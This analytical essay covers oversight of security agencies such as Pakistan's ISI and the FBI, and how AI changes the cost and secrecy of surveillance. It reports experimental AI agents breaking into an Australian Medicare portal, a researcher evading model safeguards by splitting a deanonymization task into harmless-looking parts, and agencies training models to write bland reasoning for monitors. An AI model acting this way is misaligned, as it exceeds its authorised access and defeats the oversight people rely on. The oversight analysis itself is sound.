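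In 1998, during his second term, Nawaz Sharif put General Ziauddin Butt in charge of the ISI, and the armed forces marginalised Ziauddin too. Ismail Khan reports claims that the ISI's director did not know about the army's 1999 operation at Kargil, which started a small war with India. That October, Sharif tried to make Ziauddin army chief in place of Pervez Musharraf, and Musharraf's generals overthrew Sharif the same evening.

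In her second term, Bhutto tried to build up a rival service, the civilian Intelligence Bureau. The bureau gave her a source of information that the army did not control, but it had no troops and no role abroad. It also had its own record of political manipulation, so strengthening it could have led to political capture instead of civilian control. In 1996 Bhutto was dismissed by the president she had chosen.

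In July 2008, with Musharraf's allies out of power, a new civilian government announced that the ISI would come under the Interior Ministry. The army objected, and the government retreated, saying people had "misunderstood" its order. It had not first won over the army, whose officers would have had to carry out the change. After gunmen attacked Mumbai that November, President Asif Ali Zardari asked the ISI's director to travel to India as a gesture of cooperation, but soon had to withdraw the request.

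Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani made the dispute public in December 2011. The Defence Ministry had told the Supreme Court that it had no operational control over the army or the ISI. Gilani replied in parliament that he would not accept a "state within a state". General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, the army chief, denied that he was planning a coup and said the army supported democracy. Gilani had described the problem accurately, but his speech did not change how the ISI worked. Six months later the Supreme Court removed him from office for contempt, in a separate dispute over corruption cases against Zardari.

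In October 2021, the army announced that Lieutenant General Nadeem Anjum would replace Faiz Hameed as director of the ISI. Imran Khan, then prime minister, withheld his formal approval for about three weeks. His ministers said that the choice was legally his, and that he wanted Hameed to stay a little longer because the Taliban had just taken Kabul. His opponents suspected that he wanted Hameed's help in domestic politics. Anjum got the job, and parliament voted Khan out the following April.

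If his opponents were right, a win for Khan would have brought the ISI closer to political capture. Politicians have often wanted a friendlier ISI more than a neutral one, so the army could find a party willing to benefit from the agency's interference. Sharif's alliance asked for the ISI's support against Bhutto in the late 1980s, and Grare notes that civilian leaders have helped the agency manipulate politics when it suited them.

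### The judges' letter, wiretaps and a court martial

In March 2024 six of the eight judges of the Islamabad High Court wrote to the council that disciplines judges, alleging that ISI operatives had tried to influence their cases. They described the abduction of one judge's relative and hidden cameras in another judge's home. The cabinet denied executive interference in the courts and set up an inquiry under a retired chief justice, who then declined to lead it. The Supreme Court took up the matter instead. These remain allegations, but senior judges rarely complain in this way.

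That July the government authorised ISI officers above a certain rank to intercept calls and messages. Twelve years earlier, the think tank PILDAT had written that the agencies could not monitor telephones without special permission. The law minister said that officers would use the power only against terrorists and criminals, and that anyone who misused it would face action. People already suspected the ISI of widespread tapping, so the main effect may have been to legalise what it was already doing. The authorisation also removed one of the few grounds on which a court could have ruled against the agency.

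In December 2025 a military court sentenced Faiz Hameed, a former ISI director, to 14 years in prison. Dawn's *In a first, ex-spy chief handed 14-year term* reports that he is the first former ISI director to receive a prison term from a full court martial. The case began with a property developer, who alleged that in 2017 Hameed and two other ISI officers had his home raided, seized valuables, and forced him to pay 40 million rupees and finance a television channel. In 2023 the Supreme Court advised the developer to take his complaint to the Defence Ministry, and the army opened an inquiry.

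The military said that its internal accountability system works from "facts and evidence" and that Hameed had a defence team of his choice, according to Dawn's *Ex-spymaster Faiz Hameed sentenced to 14 years under Army Act* (2025). The government welcomed the verdict. Dawn's *Timeline of Faiz Hameed’s arrest and trial* records that Ishaq Dar, the deputy prime minister, called himself one of Hameed's victims and said Hameed had apologised to him.

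But the charges were narrower than Hameed's critics wanted. He was guilty of "engaging in political activities", which Dawn's *Appeal filed against ex-spymaster Faiz Hameed’s conviction by military court* describes as covering what he did after he retired. The army therefore punished a retired general without condemning the ISI's political work under his command. TRT World's *Pakistan's former spy chief Faiz Hameed sentenced to 14 years in prison* calls Hameed a close associate of Imran Khan, who was by then the army's most prominent opponent. Khan, himself in prison, had asked for an open trial but didn't get one. Hameed has appealed to a court whose members the army chief picks, and the chief can then confirm, change or cancel the sentence.

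That official also became more powerful during the case. In November 2025 parliament passed the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which made the army chief the commander of all the armed forces, with the title Chief of Defence Forces. It also gave lifelong immunity from prosecution to officers of the highest rank, and the army chief, Asim Munir, is the only serving officer who holds it. A new Federal Constitutional Court took over constitutional cases from the Supreme Court, which had judged Beg and Durrani. The government said that modern warfare called for a unified command. That may justify merging command of the services, but it does not explain why a commander would need immunity for life.

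Munir was once the ISI's director himself. Khan removed him in 2019 after only eight months, and put Hameed in his place.

### A rogue agency or the army's arm

Many Pakistani politicians and foreign officials describe the ISI as a rogue agency, or one with rogue officers. There is some evidence for this. The Afghan war gave it money from abroad and a cause that some of its officers believed in. In 2001 Musharraf sent its director, General Mahmood Ahmed, to ask the Taliban's leader for Osama bin Laden, but Ahmed reportedly urged the leader to resist the Americans. Outsiders can't check what every section of a large secret service is doing, and quite possibly the army's leaders can't either.

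The ISI lost in three cases where its leaders and the army's leaders wanted different things. In 1988 Hamid Gul reportedly opposed holding an election that Benazir Bhutto was likely to win, but the army chief and the president held it anyway. Musharraf removed Mahmood and other officers who did not want to abandon the Taliban. When Kallue, the prime minister's choice, was director, the army carried on without the ISI.

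Kayani's promotion also suggests that the ISI was following the army. The Taliban found refuge in Pakistan's tribal areas while he was the ISI's director, from 2004 to 2007. He became army chief in 2007, which would be strange if he had been defying the army. The ISI also rigged the 2002 election in favour of Musharraf's allies, and the general who ran its political cell later said that Musharraf had asked him to do it. People from the agency like to call themselves "operators" and not "policymakers", which is self-serving but fits most of these cases.

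The ISI is therefore better understood as a disciplined part of an army that elected leaders do not control. Grare reaches much the same conclusion, arguing that the agencies matter less when the army can get its way by apparently constitutional means, and more when civilians resist the army. After gunmen shot the television journalist Hamid Mir in 2014, his channel blamed the ISI. The army chief visited the agency's headquarters to show solidarity, and the nominally civilian Defence Ministry asked for the channel to be shut down.

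The 1990 operation fits this reading less well, because a civilian president took part in it and may have started it. But he was not acting for an elected government, since he had just dismissed the one in office.

Principal-agent theory can easily explain the ISI. The agency monitors politicians on behalf of its principal, the army, which watches it and punishes it. The problem is that its principal should be the elected government. Hoover's FBI governed itself in the large areas where nobody effectively gave it orders. The ISI seems to have much less of this freedom, but it is just as far beyond an elected prime minister's control.

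### Why the remedy lies outside the agency

A self-governing agency needs overseers who can find out what it is doing and punish it. The American remedies of the 1970s relied on agencies having to respond once Congress and the courts knew about an abuse. Pakistan's Supreme Court learned a great deal about the 1990 election and about Balochistan, but nobody in the security services had to take much notice. If a reform made the ISI's officers perfectly obedient, they would obey the army chief. If a prime minister gained control of the agency, the army could move the agency's political work to Military Intelligence, as it did in 1989.

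Grare (2009), in *Reforming the Intelligence Agencies in Pakistan's Transitional Democracy*, compared Pakistan with Indonesia and Chile, two countries where elected governments had to take over intelligence services from a military regime. Chile's generals handed over power in 1990, but General Augusto Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998, and successive elected governments took years to gain full control of the intelligence services. Indonesia went through a similar process after President Suharto fell in 1998. Grare argues that in both countries, oversight became firm only as democracy did. It often depended on a few people with friends in both the military and the government, who slowly persuaded officers and ministers to trust each other.

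So better intelligence laws tend to follow a shift in power from the army to elected leaders, and cannot easily cause one. Grare still thought some steps were worth taking early. In his 2009 report, he recommended prosecuting the ISI's crimes, keeping its former officers out of the civilian Intelligence Bureau, and training police better so they could take over counterterrorism work, which the agencies use to justify their power. He argued that foreign governments should deal with Pakistan's elected leaders instead of directly with the ISI, and should make military aid conditional on better control of the agencies.

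Carnegie Endowment's *Reforming Pakistan's Intelligence Agencies* (2009) summarises a discussion of the report at which a speaker named Boggs objected that reform could set off a crippling confrontation between the government and the army. He wanted Pakistan to deal with violent extremism first. Grare answered that closer cooperation between civilians and soldiers did not rule out reform. Boggs had a point about the risk, since the army had overthrown Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in 1999. But extremism or India has always seemed more urgent than reform, so waiting for a calmer time would mean not reforming at all.

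The foreign part of Grare's plan is also outdated. It relied on aid Western countries gave while they were fighting in Afghanistan, and they left in 2021.

The domestic part depended on politicians refusing the army's help against each other. An opinion article, Asia News Network's *Key takeaways for Pakistan for reducing military interventionism*, argues that Pakistan is not a special case, since elites in Chile and Indonesia reformed far more authoritarian systems from within. Pakistan came closest to this around 2008, when its two main parties agreed to stop letting the army use them against each other. Grare credits this agreement with keeping Zardari in office as president when Kayani pressed him to resign. But it did not include Imran Khan, whose party was then small. In 2014 Khan led large protests against Sharif's government, and Grare describes him as a favourite of the security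 establishment at the time. In 2025, while Khan was in prison, both parties to the agreement voted for the Twenty-seventh Amendment.

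## What happens when an agency needs fewer people

The ISI, Hoover's FBI and the CIA's mail programme all relied on agents, clerks, translators and informants to do their secret work. Each person adds to the cost in the inequality at the start, because someone has to recruit, pay and supervise them. Each might also refuse an order or tell an outsider about it, which raises the chance of discovery. If AI did much of the work, an agency would save money and have fewer people who could refuse or talk.

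### Informants and clerks

Domestic intelligence relied far more on informants than on wiretaps, although histories of surveillance tend to dwell on wiretaps. The Church Committee reports that in a random sample of domestic intelligence cases, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance. For fiscal year 1976 the FBI budgeted over $7 million for domestic security informants, more than twice what it spent on informants against organised crime.

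Much of what this money bought was trivial. Informants went to women's liberation meetings, and one report listed every woman who attended. Another recorded that each woman at a meeting had described how she felt oppressed. A third concluded that the movement wanted to free women from being only wives and mothers, and recommended that the investigation continue. Someone had to sit through those meetings, and someone else had to write up and file the results. Informants could also embarrass the government. One man in the Ku Klux Klan beat people with chains and pistols while he was a paid informant, although he later helped to convict the murderers of a civil rights worker.

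Reading mail was slow too. The CIA's nearly 250,000 opened letters, spread over twenty years, come to about 50 per working day.

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, used far more people. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the archive that holds its files. East Germany had between 16 and 17 million inhabitants, so the Stasi had roughly one employee for every 180 people, or one for every 60 if collaborators are included.

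But those 280,000 people did not restrain the Stasi. The ruling party wanted the surveillance, so a collaborator with a bad conscience had no overseer to turn to, and the ministry grew every year. A leak only helps if someone outside the agency can and will act on it. The United States had a free press and an elected Congress, but even there refusals seem to have been rare, and the many agents who knew something about COINTELPRO kept quiet. The need for staff probably restrained these agencies mostly by limiting how many people they could watch.

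### What AI can do of this work

AI can already do some of the reading and matching that used to take investigators hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could put names to anonymous online accounts. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers' software removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person the summary described.

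The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67 percent). It named 25 wrongly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right, and it gave no name for nearly all the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25 to 52 percent of the people, and 72 to 90 percent of the names it gave were right. The researchers also tried it on genuinely anonymous people, using partly redacted interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. The agent produced 11 names from 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, though they could not be certain.

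To handle much larger numbers of accounts, Lermen and colleagues built a second system that works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as their job, interests and writing habits.
2. The system converts the clues into a string of numbers, which lets it quickly find similar profiles among thousands or millions.
3. A model reasons about the best candidates and picks the most likely one.
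4. The system gives the match a confidence score, so that its operator can discard doubtful matches.

When the researchers set the system to accept only matches that were 99 percent reliable, it linked 45.1 percent of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profiles. An older technique, designed for film ratings, linked 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from the third step, since the system linked only 4.4 percent without it. The success rate fell to 2.8 percent on a harder task, which was to link the same person's accounts across different film discussion groups on Reddit.

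Most of these tests also included the right person among the candidates. An agency looking for the author of an anonymous pamphlet can't assume the author is on its list, and if the author isn't, any name the system gives is wrong.

None of the experiments used intercepted messages, but the first step is close to what an analyst does with them. Private messages also often contain names and addresses that people leave out of public posts.

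Some of the work still needs people. Running the first system on 100,000 profiles, about as many people as the Army had files on around 1970, would cost between $100,000 and $400,000. If the Hacker News error rate held, the system would give the wrong name for about 7,400 of the profiles, and somebody would have to find those mistakes. An agency might not bother to look for them. The FBI kept opening domestic intelligence cases even though very few of them produced any advance information.

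A language model also cannot attend a meeting in somebody's living room or hide a microphone there, so it can't directly replace the informants in those 83 percent of cases. But if a group organises by email and group chat, an agency that can intercept its messages has less need to recruit a member as an informant.

Lermen and colleagues think that language models threaten privacy mainly by making investigation cheaper. The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. In the example of the agency that wants to open a protest movement's mail, suppose AI cuts the cost of the operation from 4 to 1. The net gain rises from 6 to 10 − 1 = 9. The expected penalty is still 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the agency now opens the mail, although the law, the overseers and the penalty have not changed.

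Cheaper surveillance also makes less important targets worth watching. At the old cost, the agency would open a group's mail only if it valued the result at more than 12. The lower cost reduces that threshold to 9.

### How the number of people affects a secret

Fewer participants should also make a secret last longer. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple mathematical model of this. He wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. The model assumes that everyone who knows the secret is equally likely to give it away and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If the number of people stays constant, the formula is

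**L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that each of them gives it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. φ is the chance that at least one of them does so in a year, and L is the chance that the secret is out after t years. The formula uses φ as the yearly rate of leaks, which caps the average at one leak a year however many people know, but this makes little difference to the numbers below.

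Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
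| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a secret shared by 30,000 people has a 68 percent chance of coming out within ten years. If 300 people share it, the chance is 1.2 percent. At the highest rate, the secret is almost certain to come out if 30,000 people share it, and the chance is 51 percent if 300 do.

The original paper contained a mathematical error. For groups whose members die off, some of its graphs showed the total chance of exposure falling over time. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) points out that this is impossible, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces the formula with one that adds up the risk as the number of people changes. The formula above, for a constant number of people, was already correct. In PLOS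 ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the journal's handling editor expected the conclusions to survive the error, and a critic replied that this was a reason to doubt the method.

The leak rates are a bigger problem than the calculus. The 30,000 figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins thinks the number involved could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes knew his figure was too high and chose it to keep his estimate of p cautious. But if only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a leak rate a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 300 people then has a 68 percent chance of coming out within ten years, rather than 1.2 percent.

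So the model can't predict how long 300 people will keep a secret, but it is more useful for comparisons. If an agency starts with a 68 percent risk of exposure over ten years and cuts the number of people who know the secret to a hundredth, the risk falls to about 1 percent, whether it started with 30,000 people or 300. This assumes the remaining people are as likely to talk as the ones who left. They may well be less likely, because an agency that needs only a few officers can choose its most loyal ones.

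Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that all three cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the real leak rate might be lower. Grimes admits that this bias is possible, but thinks his other assumptions are cautious enough to make up for it. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's observation that no conspirator revealed the secret in any of the three cases. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service and Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI's laboratory were all employees who discovered what others were doing and objected to it.

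If most whistleblowers come across what they report during their ordinary work, secrecy depends less on the number of conspirators than on the number of clerks, technicians and translators who work near them. Those are the people an agency could most easily replace with AI.

COINTELPRO does not fit the model, because burglars exposed it and Grimes deliberately left out exposure by outsiders. The model also can't show whether the agents' silence was surprising. If a thousand agents (an invented figure) knew about the programme for fifteen years, the chance that one of them would expose it is 6 percent at the lowest leak rate and 96 percent at the highest. A smaller staff would not necessarily have stopped the burglars, because they needed documents rather than a disillusioned agent.

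### New witnesses

An agency that replaces clerks with AI also takes on engineers for its computing centres and contractors to install and repair the equipment. The software usually records what its users do, and the person who administers it may be able to see far more than a clerk who handled one cabinet of files. That person may be a contractor, as Snowden was. An insider who has copied thousands of documents could also use AI to search them and understand the technical ones, which might otherwise take a team of experts.

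In the example, the engineers and logs could cancel out the saving on staff by making discovery a little more likely. With the cost at 1, the agency leaves the mail alone if the chance of discovery is above 9 ÷ 40 = 0.225, which is slightly more than the original 0.2.

They probably would not. An engineer can keep the computers running without knowing what the analysts use them for, and logs help only if someone outside the chain of command reads them. The agency can also use AI to look for leakers. Lermen and colleagues used AI to match anonymous writing to named people, and note that a longer list of candidates makes this harder. An agency looking for the author of an anonymous complaint about a secret programme would have a short list, because few people would have known about the programme. If the complaint came from inside, its author would almost certainly be on that list. The list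 also gets shorter as the agency cuts staff, and potential whistleblowers would know this.

### AI that refuses orders

The AI might refuse to do something unlawful, or report it. The experiments on anonymous accounts offer a little evidence about refusals. In 22 of the 33 interviews with scientists, the agent either refused the task or gave no name, but Lermen and colleagues count the two together. An earlier researcher, Li, got past the safeguards on AI systems by splitting the same kind of search into small tasks that each looked harmless, and identified six of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues identified nine scientists without splitting up the task.

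Agencies have long done something similar with people. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how planners divided up secret operations so that a single leak would reveal little. An officer who sees only one harmless piece of an operation has no reason to object, and the same is probably true of an AI.

Both experiments used AI to violate strangers' privacy, which is different from an official giving an unlawful order. They also don't show whether an AI would report such an order. It could report one only if it had a way to contact an overseer, and an agency is unlikely to provide that channel unless the law requires it.

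*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. It is about agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously follows a set of human laws as if it were a person bound by them, whether or not the person instructing it wants it to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any of its power.

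An AI that followed the law could make up for some of the protection that an agency loses when it replaces its staff. It might even work better than the staff did at the FBI, where hardly anyone seems to have thought about the law. Such an AI would probably have refused to open letters for the CIA, since the agency's own officials knew that this was a crime.

A law-following AI would probably have gone along with the NSA's collection of telephone records, because the president and later a court had approved it. In 2024, Pakistan's government formally permitted ISI officers to intercept calls, and an AI that followed this order would have had little reason to object. Much of what security agencies do rests on vague laws and secret legal opinions, so someone has to decide whose interpretation the AI should follow. If it follows that of the agency's own lawyers, it will seldom refuse.

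*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal and technical foundations of the proposal to give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. But nobody can imprison an AI or cut its pension, so any penalty meant to deter an agency still has to fall on its officials. The idea is also at an early stage. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes law-following AI as only "plausibly desirable".

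A more basic objection is that whoever trains an AI to follow the law can also train it to stop. An agency could do this in secret if it had enough skilled staff and its own copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it rented the AI from a company instead, it would also be subject to the company's usage rules.

Retraining an AI is also easier to hide than getting rid of a dissenter. Hoover had to transfer or dismiss people one at a time, and they could still remember what he had asked of them. An agency can replace every copy of a model at once, and the new version need not retain any record of the order the old one refused. Only the handful of engineers who did the retraining might know about it. Testing an AI before an agency first uses it would not reveal later changes, so inspectors would have to keep testing the version in use.

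## What overseers can learn when an agency works through AI

An inspector who wants to test a security agency's AI has to get permission to see it and then make sense of what it does. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, calls these combined problems the "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner box is the AI itself, because even its own engineers often cannot tell why it reached a particular conclusion. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security summary of her 2025 book, Deeks argues that overseers will find it increasingly hard to check the executive branch, and that even the officials who make the decisions won't fully understand them.

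Deeks assumed in her book that AGI was not imminent. When an interviewer questioned this in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she said AGI would probably create a similar but larger problem. Agencies that controlled it would gain power over those that did not, and Congress would be even less able to understand the technology.

### What each overseer needs to know

A government lawyer has to judge whether an operation is legal, ideally before it starts. The Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values* explains why AI makes this harder. If an AI system was trained on messages that an agency had collected without a required warrant, the agency's lawyers might struggle to find out, especially if a contractor had done the training. A lawyer can also ask an analyst why she suspects someone, but can't easily learn which factors an algorithm gave weight to. Even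 before AI, the intelligence director's office once misdescribed the NSA's surveillance tools to the surveillance court because it had misunderstood how they worked.

Engineers also end up making legal decisions. Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce a speed limit, using real driving data. One group had to apply the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. Their programs gave very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, because the programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted. Speed limits are among the clearest laws, and a rule about who counts as an agent of a foreign power leaves much more to the engineers, who may have no legal training.

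A congressional committee can't investigate an incident it doesn't know about. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, notes that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or how much an AI-powered weapon did by itself. Secrecy keeps them from hearing about an incident, and if they do hear about it, they may not be able to tell that AI caused it. They also may not want to ask, since both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

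An inspector general usually investigates after the event and has to establish who did what. In the Carter Page case, he could compare sworn statements with the evidence. If an agency used AI, an inspector general would also need the exact version of the model, which the agency may since have replaced, and the data and instructions it received. Deeks warns of "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it hard to tell which office was responsible for a mistake, and AI adds engineers, contractors and users who can all blame one another.

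The surveillance court has to decide whether the government has good enough grounds to watch somebody. If an AI picked the target, the judge needs to know how often it is wrong. Suppose a system examines a million people, of whom 100 are foreign agents. It flags 90 of the agents and, by mistake, 1 percent of everyone else, which is 9,999 people. Officials could truthfully tell the judge that the system correctly classifies about 99 percent of the people it examines, even though fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are foreign agents.

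Deeks expects the court to ask for the AI's error rates and details of its training data when the government applies to watch a particular person. Patel is not sure it would, and suggests Congress require the government to disclose them. Under Section 702 the government doesn't apply for each target, so Patel would have the court examine the AI during its periodic review of the programme's rules.

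### When the agency's leaders do not know

Overseers often start by questioning an agency's leaders, but the leaders may not understand their own systems. According to the Miller Center excerpt, the staff of a national commission on AI interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they didn't understand basic AI concepts. An AI agent that acts without step-by-step supervision can also do things that nobody in the organisation notices.

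In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and opened internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

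OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. It began to review earlier training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, first saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

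Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Even after the wait, the email seems to have contained a mistake. OpenAI wrote in it that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), but the company's later statement, relayed by IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

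Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI knew about the breach, but not the next 29, when it knew and had not yet told the government. OpenAI now watches its training runs in real time, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

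A security agency would be under different pressures from OpenAI, which had customers and governments to reassure and no secrecy law of the kind that binds intelligence officers. An agency could classify a similar incident, and if its AI had broken into a foreign government's computers, it would have good reason to say nothing. It might also watch its AI more closely than OpenAI watched this training run, since a stray operation could expose its other work. But its overseers would hear about the incident only if someone in the agency noticed it and chose to tell them. If nobody noticed it, even the agency's director could truthfully say he had not known.

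Suppose secrecy and opaque AI together halve the chance, from 0.2 to 0.1, that overseers discover the invented agency is opening mail. The gain, cost and penalty stay at 10, 4 and 40. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is less than the net gain of 10 − 4 = 6, so the agency opens the mail.

### Reading every record instead of a sample

AI can also leave much better evidence than human staff do. Hoover could give an order in conversation and leave no trace of it, but software can record every instruction an AI receives, every file it opens and everything it writes.

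Past investigators, such as the Justice Department lawyers who reviewed COINTELPRO, could check only a sample of the original documents. If three of 100,000 documents are incriminating and inspectors read a random 1 percent, they have about a 3 percent chance of seeing any of the three. An AI could read all 100,000, and it wouldn't need to rely on the agency's own labels, which were misleading in Martin Luther King's case.

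OpenAI's review of its agents gives some idea of how much work it takes to read everything. The company is searching about 50 petabytes of data. It estimates that one person reading without stopping would need some 66 million years to get through that much English text, according to Sada El-Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*. OpenAI's models help with the search, which uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, six months would cost about $90 million. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that by 1 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and expected the review to take months.

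Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems. That may well be right, but Anthropic was examining itself, and outsiders have to take its word for it.

To do better than that, overseers would need access to the original records and their own tools for reading them. The Senate staff who investigated the CIA's interrogations did not have their own tools. An agency that supplied the AI for reading its records could train it to overlook some of them. Even an unaltered copy of the agency's own model might be a poor choice, since it could miss the same things the original did.

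Overseers would still need people to check what an AI flags. If an AI reads ten million harmless records and wrongly flags one in a thousand, somebody has to check 10,000 false alarms. Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for the oversight offices inside agencies, and to make those offices answer directly to the congressional committees. Many agencies' chief AI officers currently have to both promote AI and make sure it respects people's rights, which gives them a reason to play down problems.

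Finally, the agency must not be able to alter the records or destroy them, as Hoover's secretary destroyed some of his files. A law could require an agency's systems to send a copy of each record to an outside body as soon as they create it. This would not help if the agency turned off the recording or ran a second, secret system. Inspectors could look for gaps by comparing the recorded work with how much the agency's computers had been running, though they would first have to know about all the computers.

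If overseers had all this, the chance of discovery in the example might rise from 0.2 to 0.3. With the other starting values unchanged, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 40 = 12, compared with a net gain of 6. The agency would still leave the mail alone, by a margin of six points instead of two. But raising the chance of discovery takes legislation, money and at least some cooperation from the agency, while secrecy and opaque AI can lower it without a new law.

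### What a model's written reasoning proves

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An inspector might hope to find an agency's motives there, which people who break the law seldom write down at every step.

How useful this record is depends on the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing it down. OpenAI tests monitorability during training and before releasing a model, which suggests that the company does not assume its models' reasoning will be candid.

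Deeks points out that an AI's explanation may sound sensible without being the real basis for what the system did. Rozenshtein, who interviewed her, replied that people also give false explanations, sometimes without realising it. Deeks answered that Congress can call an official back and keep asking questions until it gets closer to the truth, which may be harder with a machine.

An inspector can rerun an AI model on the same case with one fact changed, which he can't do with an official. If the model recommends watching a man who belongs to a protest group, the inspector can delete the membership and see whether the recommendation changes. He would need to repeat the test several times, since a model's answers vary, and the agency would need to have kept the exact model and the data. He could learn more about the real reason for the recommendation from this test than from any explanation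 the model wrote.

Written reasoning is therefore better grounds for suspicion than for clearing anyone. If a model wrote that it planned to get around a restriction, inspectors should investigate, but harmless-looking reasoning is a poor reason to stop an investigation. An agency that knew its overseers were reading the reasoning could also train its models to write blander reasoning. Records of actions are usually stronger evidence. In the Australian case, the commands the model ran and the files it opened were enough to establish the breach, whatever it had written about its intentions.

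### Telling legislators before or after

Deeks's main proposal is a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law on covert action. The president would personally approve the riskiest uses, after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and would have to notify Congress. Congress would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint committee on AI with a permanent expert staff.

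Presidential approval would make it harder for an agency to start using a dangerous system on its own, and harder for the president to deny knowing about it. It would do less to prevent political capture, since a president who wanted to misuse the system would approve it, leaving Congress to object. Rozenshtein also objected that such a law would reduce the secrecy around an agency's use of AI (the outer box) without revealing how the AI reaches its results (the inner box). Deeks largely accepted this, but thought Congress could still have an indirect effect. If legislators always asked why a system had picked one target over another, officials would have a reason to buy systems that could give some explanation. Congress could also withhold funding for a system until its accuracy improved.

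Patel doubts that notification duties will fit this technology. They are designed for a limited number of separate actions, such as a raid or a covert operation, but an AI system may run continuously. For example, an agency might get approval for a system that scores intercepted messages for signs of extremism. Six months later, an engineer might lower the score needed to flag someone, so that the system flags ten times as many people. Nobody would have launched a new operation, so it is unclear what the agency would have to report. Congress would need to define in advance which changes an agency must report. It could sensibly include a new model, a new source of data, a new purpose or a sharp rise in the number of people flagged, but an agency could still make many small changes that each fell below the reporting threshold.

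More recently, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that a government should notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would set out the intended targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed whether the operation was proportionate. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the technical staff who had reviewed the system. They argue that it is harder to keep several people's false testimony consistent than to write a false summary, but acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight.

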